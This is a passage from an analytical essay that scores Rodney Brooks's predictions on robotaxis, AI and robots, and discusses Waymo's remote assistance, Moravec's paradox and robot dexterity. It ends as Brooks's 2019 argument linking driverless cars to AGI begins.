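Brooks also allowed for slow adoption, citing IPv6 as one example. Engineers had defined this new internet addressing system by 1996 because the old one was going to run out of addresses. By his usual reasoning, he would have expected everyone to be using it by about 2010. At the end of 2017, it carried between about 2% and 20% of traffic, depending on the type.

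The 2018 post also sets a scoring rule for the driving milestones, which Brooks wrote were about "viable sustainable businesses" and not demonstrations. He said the true test would come when the owners of driverless taxis were making money.

Brooks scores his predictions by colouring their dates, and *Predictions Scorecard 2020 January 01* (Brooks 2020) explains the colours. Green means he was right. Tomato red means he was too pessimistic, for instance if something he had dated NET ("no earlier than") 2021 happened in 2020. Deep blue means he was too optimistic. He reserved a paler blue for NET predictions he had marked green if the event still had not happened years later. In January 2023 he counted 14 green predictions and one red.

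Two years later, Brooks added a verdict called "hemming and hawing", mainly because of Waymo. He uses it when something seems to have arrived much sooner than he predicted, but he thinks companies have not delivered what they promised (Brooks, 2025).

The table lists six of Brooks's predictions about taxis and AI, each scored separately. The last column gives the verdict a neutral judge would probably reach.

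| Entry | Date | Brooks's verdict | An outsider's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | NET 2022 | Has not happened, because remote staff help the cars | Right, unless the suburbs of Phoenix count as a major city |
| Such services in 10 major cities, using cars that people drive at other times | NET 2025 | Too optimistic | Right |
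| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | NET 2028 | Right, called early | Very probably right |
| Driverless taxi service in one major city with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points | NET 2032 | Hemming and hawing | Wrong by about eight years on the technology, still open on the business |
| The "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Right, with some luck | Right about the fashion, doubtful about the technology |
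| Conversational agent with long-term context, in use | 2025 | Too optimistic | Roughly right |

Later versions of the table give NET 2021 for the first entry, although Brooks says he has never changed the wording of his predictions. This is probably a copying error, and it does not affect the score. Waymo's open service near Phoenix began in October 2020, so if it counts, the prediction was wrong with either date. Brooks ruled out Chandler, the suburb where Waymo started, because few Americans would call it a major city.

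### Ten cities and fifty

The ten-city prediction is a success for Brooks. Waymo was in three cities at the start of 2025 and did not pass ten until 2026. As a rough forecast, "no earlier than 2025" was about a year too early, closer than almost any of the industry's own promises.

He was right partly by accident. The entry also required cars that people would drive themselves at other times, an idea he took from Tesla's plan for owners to rent out their cars as taxis. No such service exists in ten cities. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) admits that he "got suckered" by Musk's hype, and he now doubts it will happen before 2050.

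Brooks's fifty-city prediction doesn't come due until the end of 2027, but he scored it as correct in July 2026. He expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten during 2026 and could not see it growing fivefold the next year. Waymo has grown faster than that, reaching 15 cities by the end of October. To prove him wrong, driverless taxis would have to reach about 35 more cities in 14 months, or two and a half a month, and Waymo has been adding about one a month. Counting every large suburb as a separate city would raise the count a little, since Chandler was the 84th largest city in the country by Brooks's account, but probably not enough to reach fifty.

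### The entry for 2032

The prediction that gives Brooks the most trouble is for a taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, "even in a restricted geographical area". He explained in 2018 that he meant the kind of service Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis already provided. Waymo now appears to offer this in San Francisco and several other cities, and its cars had driven 200 million autonomous miles by August 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

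Opinion on this has followed the news. In January 2024, a few weeks after Cruise had taken its cars off the road, the Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described sceptics of robotaxis as "ultimately validated". A year later Brooks conceded that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like" the one in his prediction, eight years ahead of his date, but he did not mark himself wrong.

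His main reason is remote assistance. In 2018, he says, everyone took a self-driving car to be one that needed no human input after a passenger had told it where to go. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, counts three groups of people who keep Waymo's service going:

- agents whom passengers can call from inside the car,
- staff who can give the car commands, such as to ignore a traffic light in a power cut,
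- gig workers who go out to do things like shutting a door that a passenger left open.

Brooks has seen a driverless car apparently need remote help on his own street. In November 2025 an empty Waymo came down the steep San Francisco street while a delivery driver was unloading a nine-foot load from a truck. The car tried three times to squeeze past, and Brooks says he walked toward it each time to hold it off. It eventually turned round and left, and he inferred that a remote worker had told it how. He thinks any human driver would have understood the situation at once.

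Brooks also complains that Waymo chooses where to stop and sometimes drops him half a block from home in the rain, so he does not consider the stopping points really arbitrary.

Many readers have accused Brooks of moving the goalposts. In a January 2025 thread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, titled *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), one commenter argued that his standard is so vague that probably nothing Waymo did could meet it. The commenter said that even if the cars needed help only once in 1,000 miles, Brooks could apply that rate to the 3.26 trillion miles Americans drive each year and object to 3.26 billion interventions. Another called his criticisms of Waymo "absurd to the point of dishonesty". Others defended him, including one who said that a car operated by a human is not self-driving by any sensible definition.

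The charge is only partly fair. Brooks wrote in January 2019 that driverless meant no human in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". That was nearly two years before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public, so he did not invent the condition to avoid conceding a wrong prediction. But he has not applied it consistently. In *Predictions Scorecard 2023 January 01*, Brooks (2023) called the Cruise taxis he had taken in San Francisco "truly driverless". He withdrew this a year later, after Cruise admitted that its staff intervened a few per cent of the time. He said he had to assume the same of Waymo unless it clearly stated otherwise.

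That assumption looks wrong. In January 2025 Brooks cited reports that remote staff step in every one to two miles, and a year later he put the interval at a few miles. If Waymo's cars had needed help every mile and a half in February 2026, each of the roughly 70 agents on duty would have had to handle a new request every 16 seconds, day and night. California's data imply one stop about every 204 miles. Some requests may not involve a stop, so the true rate of requests could be higher, but it is hard to see how it could be a hundred times higher.

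Waymo's remote staff advise its cars rather than operate them. SAE's standard allows a Level 4 car to get such advice, so Brooks is mistaken when he says that remote help falls short of Level 4 by definition. He is right that paying remote staff reduces the savings from having no driver, but with one agent for every 43 cars, most of the savings remain.

Brooks's best defence, which he hardly uses, is that he said at the outset he was predicting profitable businesses. The division of Alphabet that contains Waymo still loses several times its revenue. In January 2023 he called self-driving taxis "decades away from profitability", as quoted in Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones on Crypto, Metaverse, Robots* (2023). If he scored the prediction on profit, it would still be open under a rule he published in 2018, and nobody could accuse him of changing the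 rule.

Brooks was about eight years too pessimistic about when self-driving cars would work, but he may still be right about when they will become profitable. The distinction matters for AI risk because an AI system can do harm without being profitable.

His entries also came true in the wrong order. He expected driverless taxis with fixed stops to reach 50 cities before any service let riders choose their stops in even one. He also thought driverless cars would spread through special lanes and zones closed to human drivers, and that cities would rebuild around them. No American city has done this. Waymo's cars learned to share ordinary streets with everyone else, and the company then expanded slowly from city to city. Brooks was right that driverless cars would spread slowly but largely wrong about why, which makes it harder to apply his dates to another technology.

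### The next big thing in AI

In 2018, the fashionable method in AI was deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers that learn from examples. Brooks predicted that between 2023 and 2027 people would agree on a "next big thing" beyond it. He added that it would be something somebody was already working on and that papers already described.

He now says the next big thing was large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT. The paper that made them possible, *Attention Is All You Need*, came out in June 2017, so that detail was right. He admits that he was "lucky on that date", as ChatGPT appeared a month before 2023 began, and that he had no idea the next big thing would be language models. A year before his verdict, he thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

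Critics object that LLMs are deep learning. They are very large neural networks trained on a great deal of text, so nothing "beyond" deep learning has come along.

In January 2018, a commenter called Yann, apparently the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, told Brooks that the general idea of deep learning was not going away. Brooks agreed. He said he meant that the hype around it would burst and that AI would get "a new poster child", which applicants to graduate schools would mention more often than deep learning. On that reading he was largely right, because people started talking about LLMs instead. But the bubble never burst, and companies put far more money into the same basic method.

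Several of his AI predictions are likewise about opinion. For example, he predicted that by 2020 the popular press would start running stories that the era of deep learning was over. Such a forecast can come true even if the stories are wrong, so its success is weak evidence of what AI will be able to do.

Brooks was harder on himself over the conversational agent. He had expected an agent that kept track of long-term context to be in use in 2025. In January 2026 he marked this as too optimistic because, he said, LLMs lack a proper memory of events. Many users would disagree, since OpenAI began giving ChatGPT a memory of earlier conversations in 2024 and extended it in 2025. Brooks is slow to accept that any technology has arrived, whether that helps or hurts his score. He loses a point for it here, but it helps him far more often because so many of his dates are "no earlier than" (NET) predictions.

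Brooks's 2018 claim with the most bearing on AI risk was not in his tables and had no date. He wrote that no general intelligence would suddenly be able to do all sorts of things, and that AI would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come". He guessed that researchers were less than 1% of the way to human-level intelligence, though he admitted he had made the number up. In a 2019 essay he argued at greater length that AGI was far away. He now acknowledges that a single language model can translate between languages and discuss almost any subject, and that specialised versions write useful software. Such a model is very different from a collection of point solutions. In January 2024 he also warned of a possible AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, "just around the corner", but it has not come.

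### Errors that a NET date cannot catch

A NET date is wrong only if the event happens sooner. "NET 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2060 or never. One Hacker News commenter pointed out that anybody could predict flying cars in widespread use NET 2025 and be right. Another replied that Brooks was answering executives who had promised these things within a few years, which made his dates bold.

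The reply is partly convincing. In 2017, Brooks collected 20 predictions about driverless cars, most of them by executives. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and he says none of those had come true. Readers also called him a pessimist for saying that electric cars would not make up 30% of American car sales before 2027. The highest share in any quarter up to late 2025 was 10.5%.

But it is easier to say that other people's forecasts are too early than to say when something will happen. Brooks predicted a motorway lane reserved for driverless cars no earlier than 2021, and profitable garages where cars park themselves no earlier than 2023. He presumably didn't mean that these would still be missing in 2026, yet the predictions count as correct. The pale blue category was meant for such cases, but he said only that he might use it, and by 2023 he had applied it to one driving prediction.

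NET dates can't have a Brier score either, because they come without probabilities. To see how uncertain this leaves the score, suppose that NET means a 10% chance of the event happening before the stated year, and consider two of his taxi entries. The service had not reached ten cities before 2025, so the outcome for the 2025 entry is 0. For the 2032 entry, suppose first that Waymo's service counts, which makes the outcome 1.

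| Probability given to both events | Ten cities before 2025 | Arbitrary stops before 2032 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 30% | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 | 0.29 |
| 50% | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 | 0.25 |

At 10%, Brooks scores much worse than someone who answered 50% to both questions. If Waymo doesn't count and no service qualifies before 2032, his average falls to 0.01, which is close to perfect. His score therefore depends on the definition of "driverless", which Brooks himself decides.

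We also can't judge from a single event whether a probability was sensible. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who made bets on a very similar ten-city question, writes in *Self driving car bets* that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. If he is right, Brooks's good score on the ten cities at 10% was partly luck.

Brooks's results allow a rough check of what he meant by NET. Seventeen of his NET dates had passed by January 2026. If each had a 10% chance of failing, one or two should have failed, and he had marked one prediction red by 2023. So 10% is a plausible reading, but with so few dates, 5% or 20% would be plausible too. He could have avoided this ambiguity by giving the years by which he thought each event 10%, 50% and 90% likely. A commenter in the Hacker News thread suggested a simpler improvement, putting the scorecard on an independent forecasting site.

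### The July 2026 revision

By 2026 few of the original dates were left, and in late July Brooks retired the long tables with their columns of comments. He will still write about the same three subjects each January and mention old predictions when their dates come up. In the same post he settled seven entries early:

- Driverless taxis in 50 cities, NET 2028: right.
- A large city closing an area to human drivers, NET 2027: right.
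- Electric cars at 30% of US sales, NET 2027: right.
- A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks, NET 2028: right.
- A robot that carries parcels from the van into the house, NET 2028: right.
- Regular orbital flights for paying customers, NET 2027: right.
- Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week, BY 2026: too optimistic.

Brooks was right on all six NETs and wrong on the only BY. He introduces the two space entries by saying events have guaranteed that both were correct, but concedes a few paragraphs later that he was too optimistic about one. He also says that his prediction of the closing of a city area by 2031, the only BY in the driving table, is "in grave danger". This suggests that his record on NETs overstates how well he judges timing, though it doesn't make him a poor forecaster.

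Brooks also announced that he would relax his definition for the fifty-city prediction and count services with remote helpers, since the world had changed. This is odd because he still expected that prediction to be right, but the same change would force him to mark the 2032 entry wrong.

### The predictions for 2026 to 2035

Brooks published five new predictions in spring 2025 and will track them until January 2036. *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* covers quantum computers, self-driving cars, humanoid robots, new kinds of neural computation and LLMs. The predictions have no dates apart from the end of that decade, and most would be harder to score than those on the 2018 list.

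Brooks predicts that Waymo and Zoox will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States and that "no one else matters". He says the key measure will be how often humans intervene, because profit depends on it, but he doesn't say what rate would be good enough. A number could also have settled the 2032 argument.

Brooks's dismissal of Tesla is at least clear enough to test. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was not on a path to a real service and was years away from any realistic use of a taxi without a steering wheel. Before the end of the year, Tesla had registered its Cybercabs in Texas and appeared to be running unsupervised taxis in Austin. Waymo is still far ahead, and Tesla may yet fail, but the claim that only Waymo matters already looks too strong.

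Brooks predicts that explaining which data led to which outputs will be the key to deploying language models in ways that are not annoying, dangerous or stupid. He also expects companies to surround LLMs with mechanisms that keep them "boxed in", and to compete over those mechanisms. In January 2026 he pointed to the citations that Google's Gemini gives and the rapid improvement of coding assistants as early signs. A citation lets the user check a claim, but it doesn't trace the answer back to the training data. If citations are enough, the prediction had nearly come true when he made it. Otherwise, companies have deployed LLMs very widely without the feature he considers key, and he would have to argue that those deployments are annoying, dangerous or stupid.

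Brooks still thinks that research, hype and deployment each move at their own speed and that people confuse them, an idea he develops in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. The missing dates matter. In 2018 he gave years for how fast he expected things to move, so outsiders can now tell where he was right.

### Filip Piekniewski's AI winter

Few other robotics or machine-learning researchers review their own forecasts in public. Filip Piekniewski, a computer-vision researcher, is one who did. In his May 2018 post "AI winter is well on its way", which drew nearly a quarter of a million views, he argued that the hype around AI was starting to break down, above all in self-driving cars, and he promised to review his claims periodically.

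Piekniewski (2018) published the first full review that October in *AI winter*. His evidence about cars was that Tesla had again put off its coast-to-coast drive, Cruise was missing its internal targets, and Uber had cut back. He also saw the closure of Rethink Robotics, a company Brooks had founded, as a sign of how hard robots were to sell. He thought Waymo was nowhere near "actually deploying anything seriously", which remained a fair description for about two more years.

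Piekniewski was much more wrong about AI. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, had been promoting what he called "software 2.0", in which engineers train programs on examples instead of writing code. Piekniewski was "pretty certain" that this would fail like the self-programming computers of the 1980s, which ended in an AI winter. Language models are software of this kind. Neither his doubts about cars nor Brooks's helped them foresee language models, though Brooks did leave room on his list for something new.

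Piekniewski gave no dates or probabilities, so it is difficult to say when the AI winter he predicted should have arrived. He could always say that it had not come yet, and he described hype as a "lagging indicator". Around the time California suspended Cruise, he was nearly ready to write off the whole driverless industry, according to *I lost my license* by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI hype. Marcus thought Piekniewski "could well be right". Waymo has since grown to 15 cities.

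Piekniewski made one testable claim in the 2018 review when he wrote that, last he checked, AI had still not solved Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that learning programs had long failed to beat. Three days later he added a note saying that OpenAI had solved it.

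## Robot hands, humanoid robots and Moravec's paradox

Brooks and Piekniewski both predicted the progress of self-driving cars better than that of language models. Moravec's paradox, an old observation from robotics, may explain the difference. It is also relevant to the engineers' other piece of evidence, the continued absence of household robots.

### What Moravec wrote

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. People usually state Moravec's paradox more broadly, as a general rule that tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines, and vice versa.

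*On logic and generative AI* (Gurevich and Blass, 2024) reprints the passage at length. Moravec recalls that in the early 1970s some people who built reasoning programs suspected that robots did badly because less able people worked on them. He thought the real reason was evolution. For about a billion years, animals have had to see and move to survive, and the large sensory and motor parts of the brain carry the results. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. Moravec called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and believed it seems difficult only because we have not yet mastered it.

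Marvin Minsky, another pioneer of AI, said more briefly that "easy things are hard". Melanie Mitchell quotes him in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) and adds that people are mostly unaware of how complex their own thinking is.

A skill's age can't fully explain how hard it is for computers. Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds a second condition, that evolution must have strongly rewarded improvement in the skill. Communication doesn't meet this condition because an animal gains little from communicating well if the rest of its species can't.

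Erdil also corrects Moravec's picture of a brain with a billion years of experience stored in it. Recording the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, but the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, so genes can't specify each connection. They can only shape the brain's layout and how it learns, and the brain's advantage in seeing and moving probably comes from these. Erdil thinks these skills look easy because nearly everyone is about equally good at them, whereas people differ enormously at chess or mathematics.

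The evolutionary account fits the history of robotics only loosely. Animals moved around for hundreds of millions of years before primates had nimble fingers, so by that account walking should have been harder to build than hand control. But robots can now run and somersault, at least on floors they have practised on, while robot hands still struggle to handle a shirt.

### Is the paradox a selection effect?

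In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that the pattern comes from what researchers choose to study. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing noughts and crosses or judging how bright a picture is, but nobody writes papers about them. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or reading undeciphered scripts, and serious researchers mostly avoid them. The remaining tasks are those where people and machines differ, such as playing football, which is easy for people but not for machines, and searching the web, which machines do far better.

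This effect could be strong. Suppose 100 tasks include 25 that are easy for both humans and machines, 25 that are hard for both, 25 that are easy only for humans and 25 that are easy only for machines. Human and machine difficulty are then uncorrelated. If researchers ignore 20 of the tasks that are easy for both and 20 that are hard for both, the correlation across the remaining 60 falls from 0 to about −0.67, although no task has become easier or harder.

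The forum post *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* similarly argues that people remember the surprising cases. It concludes that human and machine difficulty are largely unrelated rather than opposite. One commenter defends Moravec's narrower claim about perception. Another suggests that human ability covers only a narrow range of each kind of problem. People can easily handle three symbols in their heads but find thirty very hard, while a computer that can manage three can usually manage thirty. If so, most tasks would be trivial for one and nearly impossible for the other.

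Narayanan says nobody has ever tested the paradox. A proper test would take a fair sample of tasks, including physical ones, and measure people and machines on each. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal 2025) comes closest in breadth, with about 19,000 tasks from American jobs. Management and science ranked as the most open to automation, and construction and maintenance among the least, which Schaal calls consistent with Moravec. But he had AI models score the tasks on features that are important in the theory, such as how much people vary in performance. He didn't measure whether any machine could do the work, so his index shows what the theory implies but can't confirm it.

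Several studies did measure performance, though only on tasks a computer can do without a body. In three of them, people and models tended to find the same things hard:

- *HUME* (2025) compared them on tasks such as sorting and matching texts by meaning, and found a correlation of 0.52 across 19 combinations of task and language.
- *The Shared Word* (2026) used Dutch word puzzles. Models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved, although GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 72.5% of the 43 that every human judgment got wrong.
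- In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the research group METR found that models' success rate falls steadily as the time a person needs goes up.

For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote simple questions, some with pictures, and gave them to people and to 18 AI models. People did best on visual questions and worst on mathematical and symbolic ones, and the models did the opposite. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model scores was −0.64.

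The way the questions were selected probably explains some of that figure. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once. Models are very good at arithmetic and logic, so writers need trickier questions to make them fail, and more people get those questions wrong too. In the visual categories, a simple question about counting mugs can make a model fail.

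Kelly and colleagues also tested the effect of giving Google's Gemini 4 Carbon more time to reason. The share of mathematical question families it got right every time rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but on visual questions the share rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. The much larger gain in mathematics is roughly what Moravec would have expected.

The three positive results don't contradict Moravec either. Long sums can be harder than short ones for both people and machines, even though sums in general are easier for machines than catching a ball. The popular rule that human and machine difficulty are opposites looks false. Moravec's own comparison of reasoning with perception and movement has held up better, but it rests on experience in the field rather than a fair test.

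### Why hands are hard

In 1961 Heinrich Ernst, a doctoral student at MIT, got a computer-controlled arm to pick up and stack blocks. Most robots still grip things with suction cups or with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks wrote in September 2025 that nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry.

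Part of the difficulty is touch. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long, though she can still see and can feel with the rest of her hand. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, around 1,000 in each fingertip. Some of these receptors detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip.

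Slipping matters because a hand has to press hard enough to hold an object without crushing it. If two fingers hold an object of mass m, each must press with a force of at least mg/(2μ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures how well the surface grips. For a 300-gram glass, that force is about 3 newtons when μ is 0.5, but more than 7 newtons if the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.2. The wet glass may look much the same to a camera, so a robot without touch has to guess how hard to squeeze, squeeze hard every time, or drop some glasses.

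Good data are also scarce. People often teach a robot by steering it through a task of 10 to 30 seconds several hundred times, then training a neural network to imitate the recordings. Three hundred 20-second recordings add up to 1 hour 40 minutes of data. Gurevich and Blass quote Yann LeCun's estimate that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text.

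The robot recordings are few and of poor quality. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, notes that the person steering the robot usually gets no feedback about touch or wrist force, can do little more with the fingers than open and close them, and is precise only to within one to three centimetres. This much control is enough to fold towels, so robot companies often film their machines doing that.

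### Wrong data and the wrong thing to learn

Brooks's essay is mainly about Figure and Tesla, two companies that planned to train humanoid robots on video of people doing chores. He thinks they are collecting the wrong data. Brooks argues that the successes enthusiasts cite for learning from raw data, in speech, images and text, each relied on earlier engineering. Speech software starts with filtering that telephone engineers developed to keep what a listener needs. Image software has a structure borrowed from research on the brains of cats and monkeys, and language models work on text already cut into common fragments. People have long known how to record and transmit speech, pictures and writing, but nobody has an equivalent method for touch.

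Brooks also thinks the robots are learning the wrong thing. Most projects train a policy, a rule that maps what the sensors detect now to what the robot should do now. People seem to follow a plan, such as finding the keys, gripping them and pulling them out, and use touch to adjust each step. If so, a robot would have to learn the plan as well as the adjustments. In January 2026 Brooks said he was confident about both points for at least the next ten years. He was less sure of his further suggestion that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

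A commenter on the essay raised language models as an awkward precedent. They mastered language from text alone, which sceptics had said was impossible because words refer to things a machine has never seen or felt. Brooks admits that this surprised him. Perhaps enough video would make up for the lack of touch in the same way.

Brooks's account of the telephone suggests a way to tell which jobs a robot could learn from pictures alone. Engineers knew that a compressed call still held everything necessary because a person at the other end could understand it. Similarly, if a person can do a job by steering a robot with only a camera view, the pictures contain enough information for a robot to learn the job, at least in principle. People can fold towels this way, but they can't find keys at the bottom of a bag, an example Brooks gives. So he is probably right that a robot can't learn full human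 dexterity from pictures alone, but it could do many useful chores without that dexterity.

Some of the industry has moved towards Brooks's view. In October 2025, a few weeks after his essay, Figure introduced a robot whose fingertips can detect a force of about three grams. He praises an MIT project in which a person wears a robot hand attached to a glove and feels the forces at its joints while teaching it.

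Brooks has a commercial interest here. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots, and he says investors have asked him why anyone would want them when humanoids are about to take over. But he has unusual experience, since one of his earlier companies sold factories thousands of robots with humanlike arms.

### Why a bigger robot is more dangerous

Today's walking robots balance by using powerful motors to correct every wobble. If one falls, its stiff metal legs can swing fast enough to injure anyone nearby. Brooks warns that full-sized humanoids are much more dangerous to stand beside than small ones, which seem safe. A robot's mass grows with the cube of its height if its proportions stay the same, so a robot twice as tall has eight times the mass and needs about eight times the energy to move its limbs in the same way.

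Brooks's figure is too low for a fall. A robot scaled up to twice the height has eight times the mass and falls twice as far, so its fall releases 16 times as much energy. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-sized walking robot.

Makers have responded with lighter machines, but a light robot can't hold up an elderly person who stumbles. The usual safety measure on factory robots, a red button that cuts the power, would make a balancing robot fall over. A commenter who appeared to speak for Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid called Digit, replied that robots can work behind barriers for now and that 24 months was a conservative estimate for when one would be safe enough to work outside them. Brooks answered, "All future timelines are conservative until they are not."

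### The robot entries on the 2018 list

Brooks's 2018 list included several physical abilities that a useful household or delivery robot would need. The table uses the same scoring as for his taxi entries, and NET again means "no earlier than".

| Entry | Date | Brooks's verdict | An outsider's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open, with very slow progress | Open |
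| Robot that gets around almost any US home, including steps and clutter: laboratory demonstration | NET 2026 | None so far | Right |
| The same robot as a product | NET 2030 if expensive, NET 2035 if affordable | "In real danger" | Open |
| Physical care of the elderly, over several tasks | NET 2028 | Right, called early | Very probably right |
| Delivery from the van to inside the front door: laboratory demonstration | NET 2025 | None so far | Right |
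| The same delivery robot in use | NET 2028 | Right, called early | Very probably right |

In his July 2026 update, Brooks judged these dates to be "in real danger", which is odd because a "no earlier than" (NET) date can't be proved wrong by a robot arriving late. He evidently treats the dates as rough estimates of when the robot will arrive, and now thinks they are too early. He says the homes in humanoid companies' films are sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody else around. He knows how much untidier real homes are, because one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots in them.

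He had expected the growing shortage of carers for elderly people to bring in money for basic research. It didn't, and he knows of no robot that can reliably do even one of the jobs he listed, such as helping someone out of bed.

A 2019 film from Ford and Agility Robotics came close to meeting the delivery entry. It shows a humanoid getting out of a van and carrying a parcel up three steps, but the robot leaves the parcel outside the door, and Brooks regards the film as theatre. Today's food-delivery robots still need a person to load them, a customer to unload them and a remote operator in case of trouble.

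He predicts that in the decade to 2036 usable dexterity "will remain pathetic compared to human hands". He allows that it may improve markedly and still be pathetic, so the prediction will be hard to prove wrong. Holson has proposed an easier test to score, a set of 15 household challenges that any eight-year-old could do, including hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out.

### What robots achieved in 2025 and 2026

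The best results are more encouraging than Brooks's view. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, tested a wheeled two-armed robot in homes it had never seen. It put dishes in the sink, put clothes away and made beds, but it often made mistakes. After training on data from about 100 places, it did nearly as well in a new home as a version trained in that home. Its control software combined that robot data with a model trained on pictures and text from the web.

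That November the company reported that robots that also learned from their own attempts had made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. This practice roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks.

Physical Intelligence then tried some of Holson's challenges, using less than nine hours of training data for each. Its robots succeeded in about half of their attempts. They could turn a key and wash a greasy pan, but the company didn't attempt the shirt challenge because the gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve.

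A much narrower task produced the best success rate. In spring 2025, a pair of fixed arms from Dyna Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours at about 60% of human speed, and 99.4% came out right. Even with that success rate at each step, a robot would finish only about 89% of 20-step jobs without an error, and at 90% per step it would finish about 12%. Household robots therefore face the same gap between a good demonstration and a dependable service as driverless cars did.

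Humanoids had also done some practical work by January 2026, when Brooks wrote that they had not demonstrated any. Figure had already reported that its robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina during 2025, and Agility's Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 plastic crates in a warehouse in Georgia. Both jobs were repetitive and took place in areas arranged for the robots, so they don't show that a humanoid could cope in a home. That same month, Figure released a film of its robot emptying and refilling a dishwasher for four minutes without help, but one successful run doesn't show how often the robot succeeds.

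Brooks's claims about remote control are better supported. At a Tesla event in October 2024, people remotely helped operate the humanoids that served drinks and chatted with guests. A year later, 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 household humanoid. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried Neo, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled everything it did, and the robot took about five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher. 1X planned to have staff operate Neo remotely in customers' homes for chores the robot had not yet learned. One Waymo remote-assistance agent advises dozens of cars, but a person who moves a robot's arms can serve only one household at a time, so the robot saves no labour.

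Some robotics researchers expect much faster progress than Brooks does. Sergey Levine, co-founder of Physical Intelligence and a professor at Berkeley, said in September 2025 that five years was a reasonable median estimate for a robot that could run a household by itself. If Brooks's NET 2030 means a 10% chance of an expensive home robot before that year, his odds differ from Levine's, but not wildly. The head of one humanoid company went much further and forecast robots in 10% of American households by 2030, or about 13 million homes. Other makers are more cautious. Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, the hand-held computer that Apple launched too early in the 1990s.

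### What slow hands predict

In December 2024 Erdil used the paradox to forecast that AI would automate much of mathematics, scientific research and programming before plumbing, car repair or surgery. AI has since advanced quickly in mathematics and programming, while robot hands have improved much more slowly. This is only weak evidence for the theory, because anyone who extended the trends of 2024 would have made the same forecast.

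Narayanan offers a different explanation, that AI improves fastest where it can check its answers quickly and easily. A computer can test a program or a proof thousands of times an hour. A robot learning to fold shirts has to practise on real ones, because soft cloth is difficult to simulate. This would also explain why robots learned to walk before they learned to handle objects, since a simulator can model a stiff robot on a hard floor fairly well. On this view, AI will do less well at open-ended work such as law, where nobody can grade millions of arguments at once.

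Some engineers cite the lack of household robots as a reason to expect slow progress in AI generally, but neither Moravec's theory nor Narayanan's supports that inference. Moravec's would lead us to expect slow progress in robot hands even while AI improves quickly at abstract work. In Narayanan's view, the speed of progress in abstract work depends on how easily a machine can check that work, which has nothing to do with hands.

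The paradox also doesn't guarantee that progress on robot hands will stay slow. Narayanan points out that computer vision was once a standard example of something hard for machines. Then in about 2012 deep learning improved it dramatically, using ideas that mostly predated Moravec's book.

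## The argument from slow cars to remote AI danger

Slow progress with robot hands is poor evidence that AI will improve slowly at everything else. In 2019 Rodney Brooks published an argument that seems to avoid this problem. It requires only that a machine with all of a person's abilities could drive, so it can hold even if different kinds of AI improve at different rates.

### Brooks's essay of May 2019

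Brooks was responding to a magazine article about executives backing away from their dates for driverless cars. He had just made a forecast of his own. After Musk promised a million robotaxis for 2020, Brooks predicted on Twitter that the number of Tesla taxis running without a safety driver at the end of that year would be zero, and he was right. Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, then went on from cars to artificial general intelligence (AGI):

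1. An AGI with human-level abilities could drive a car at least as well as a person.
2. Driving takes much less than full human intelligence, so it is a "lower bound" on AGI, and driverless cars should come first.
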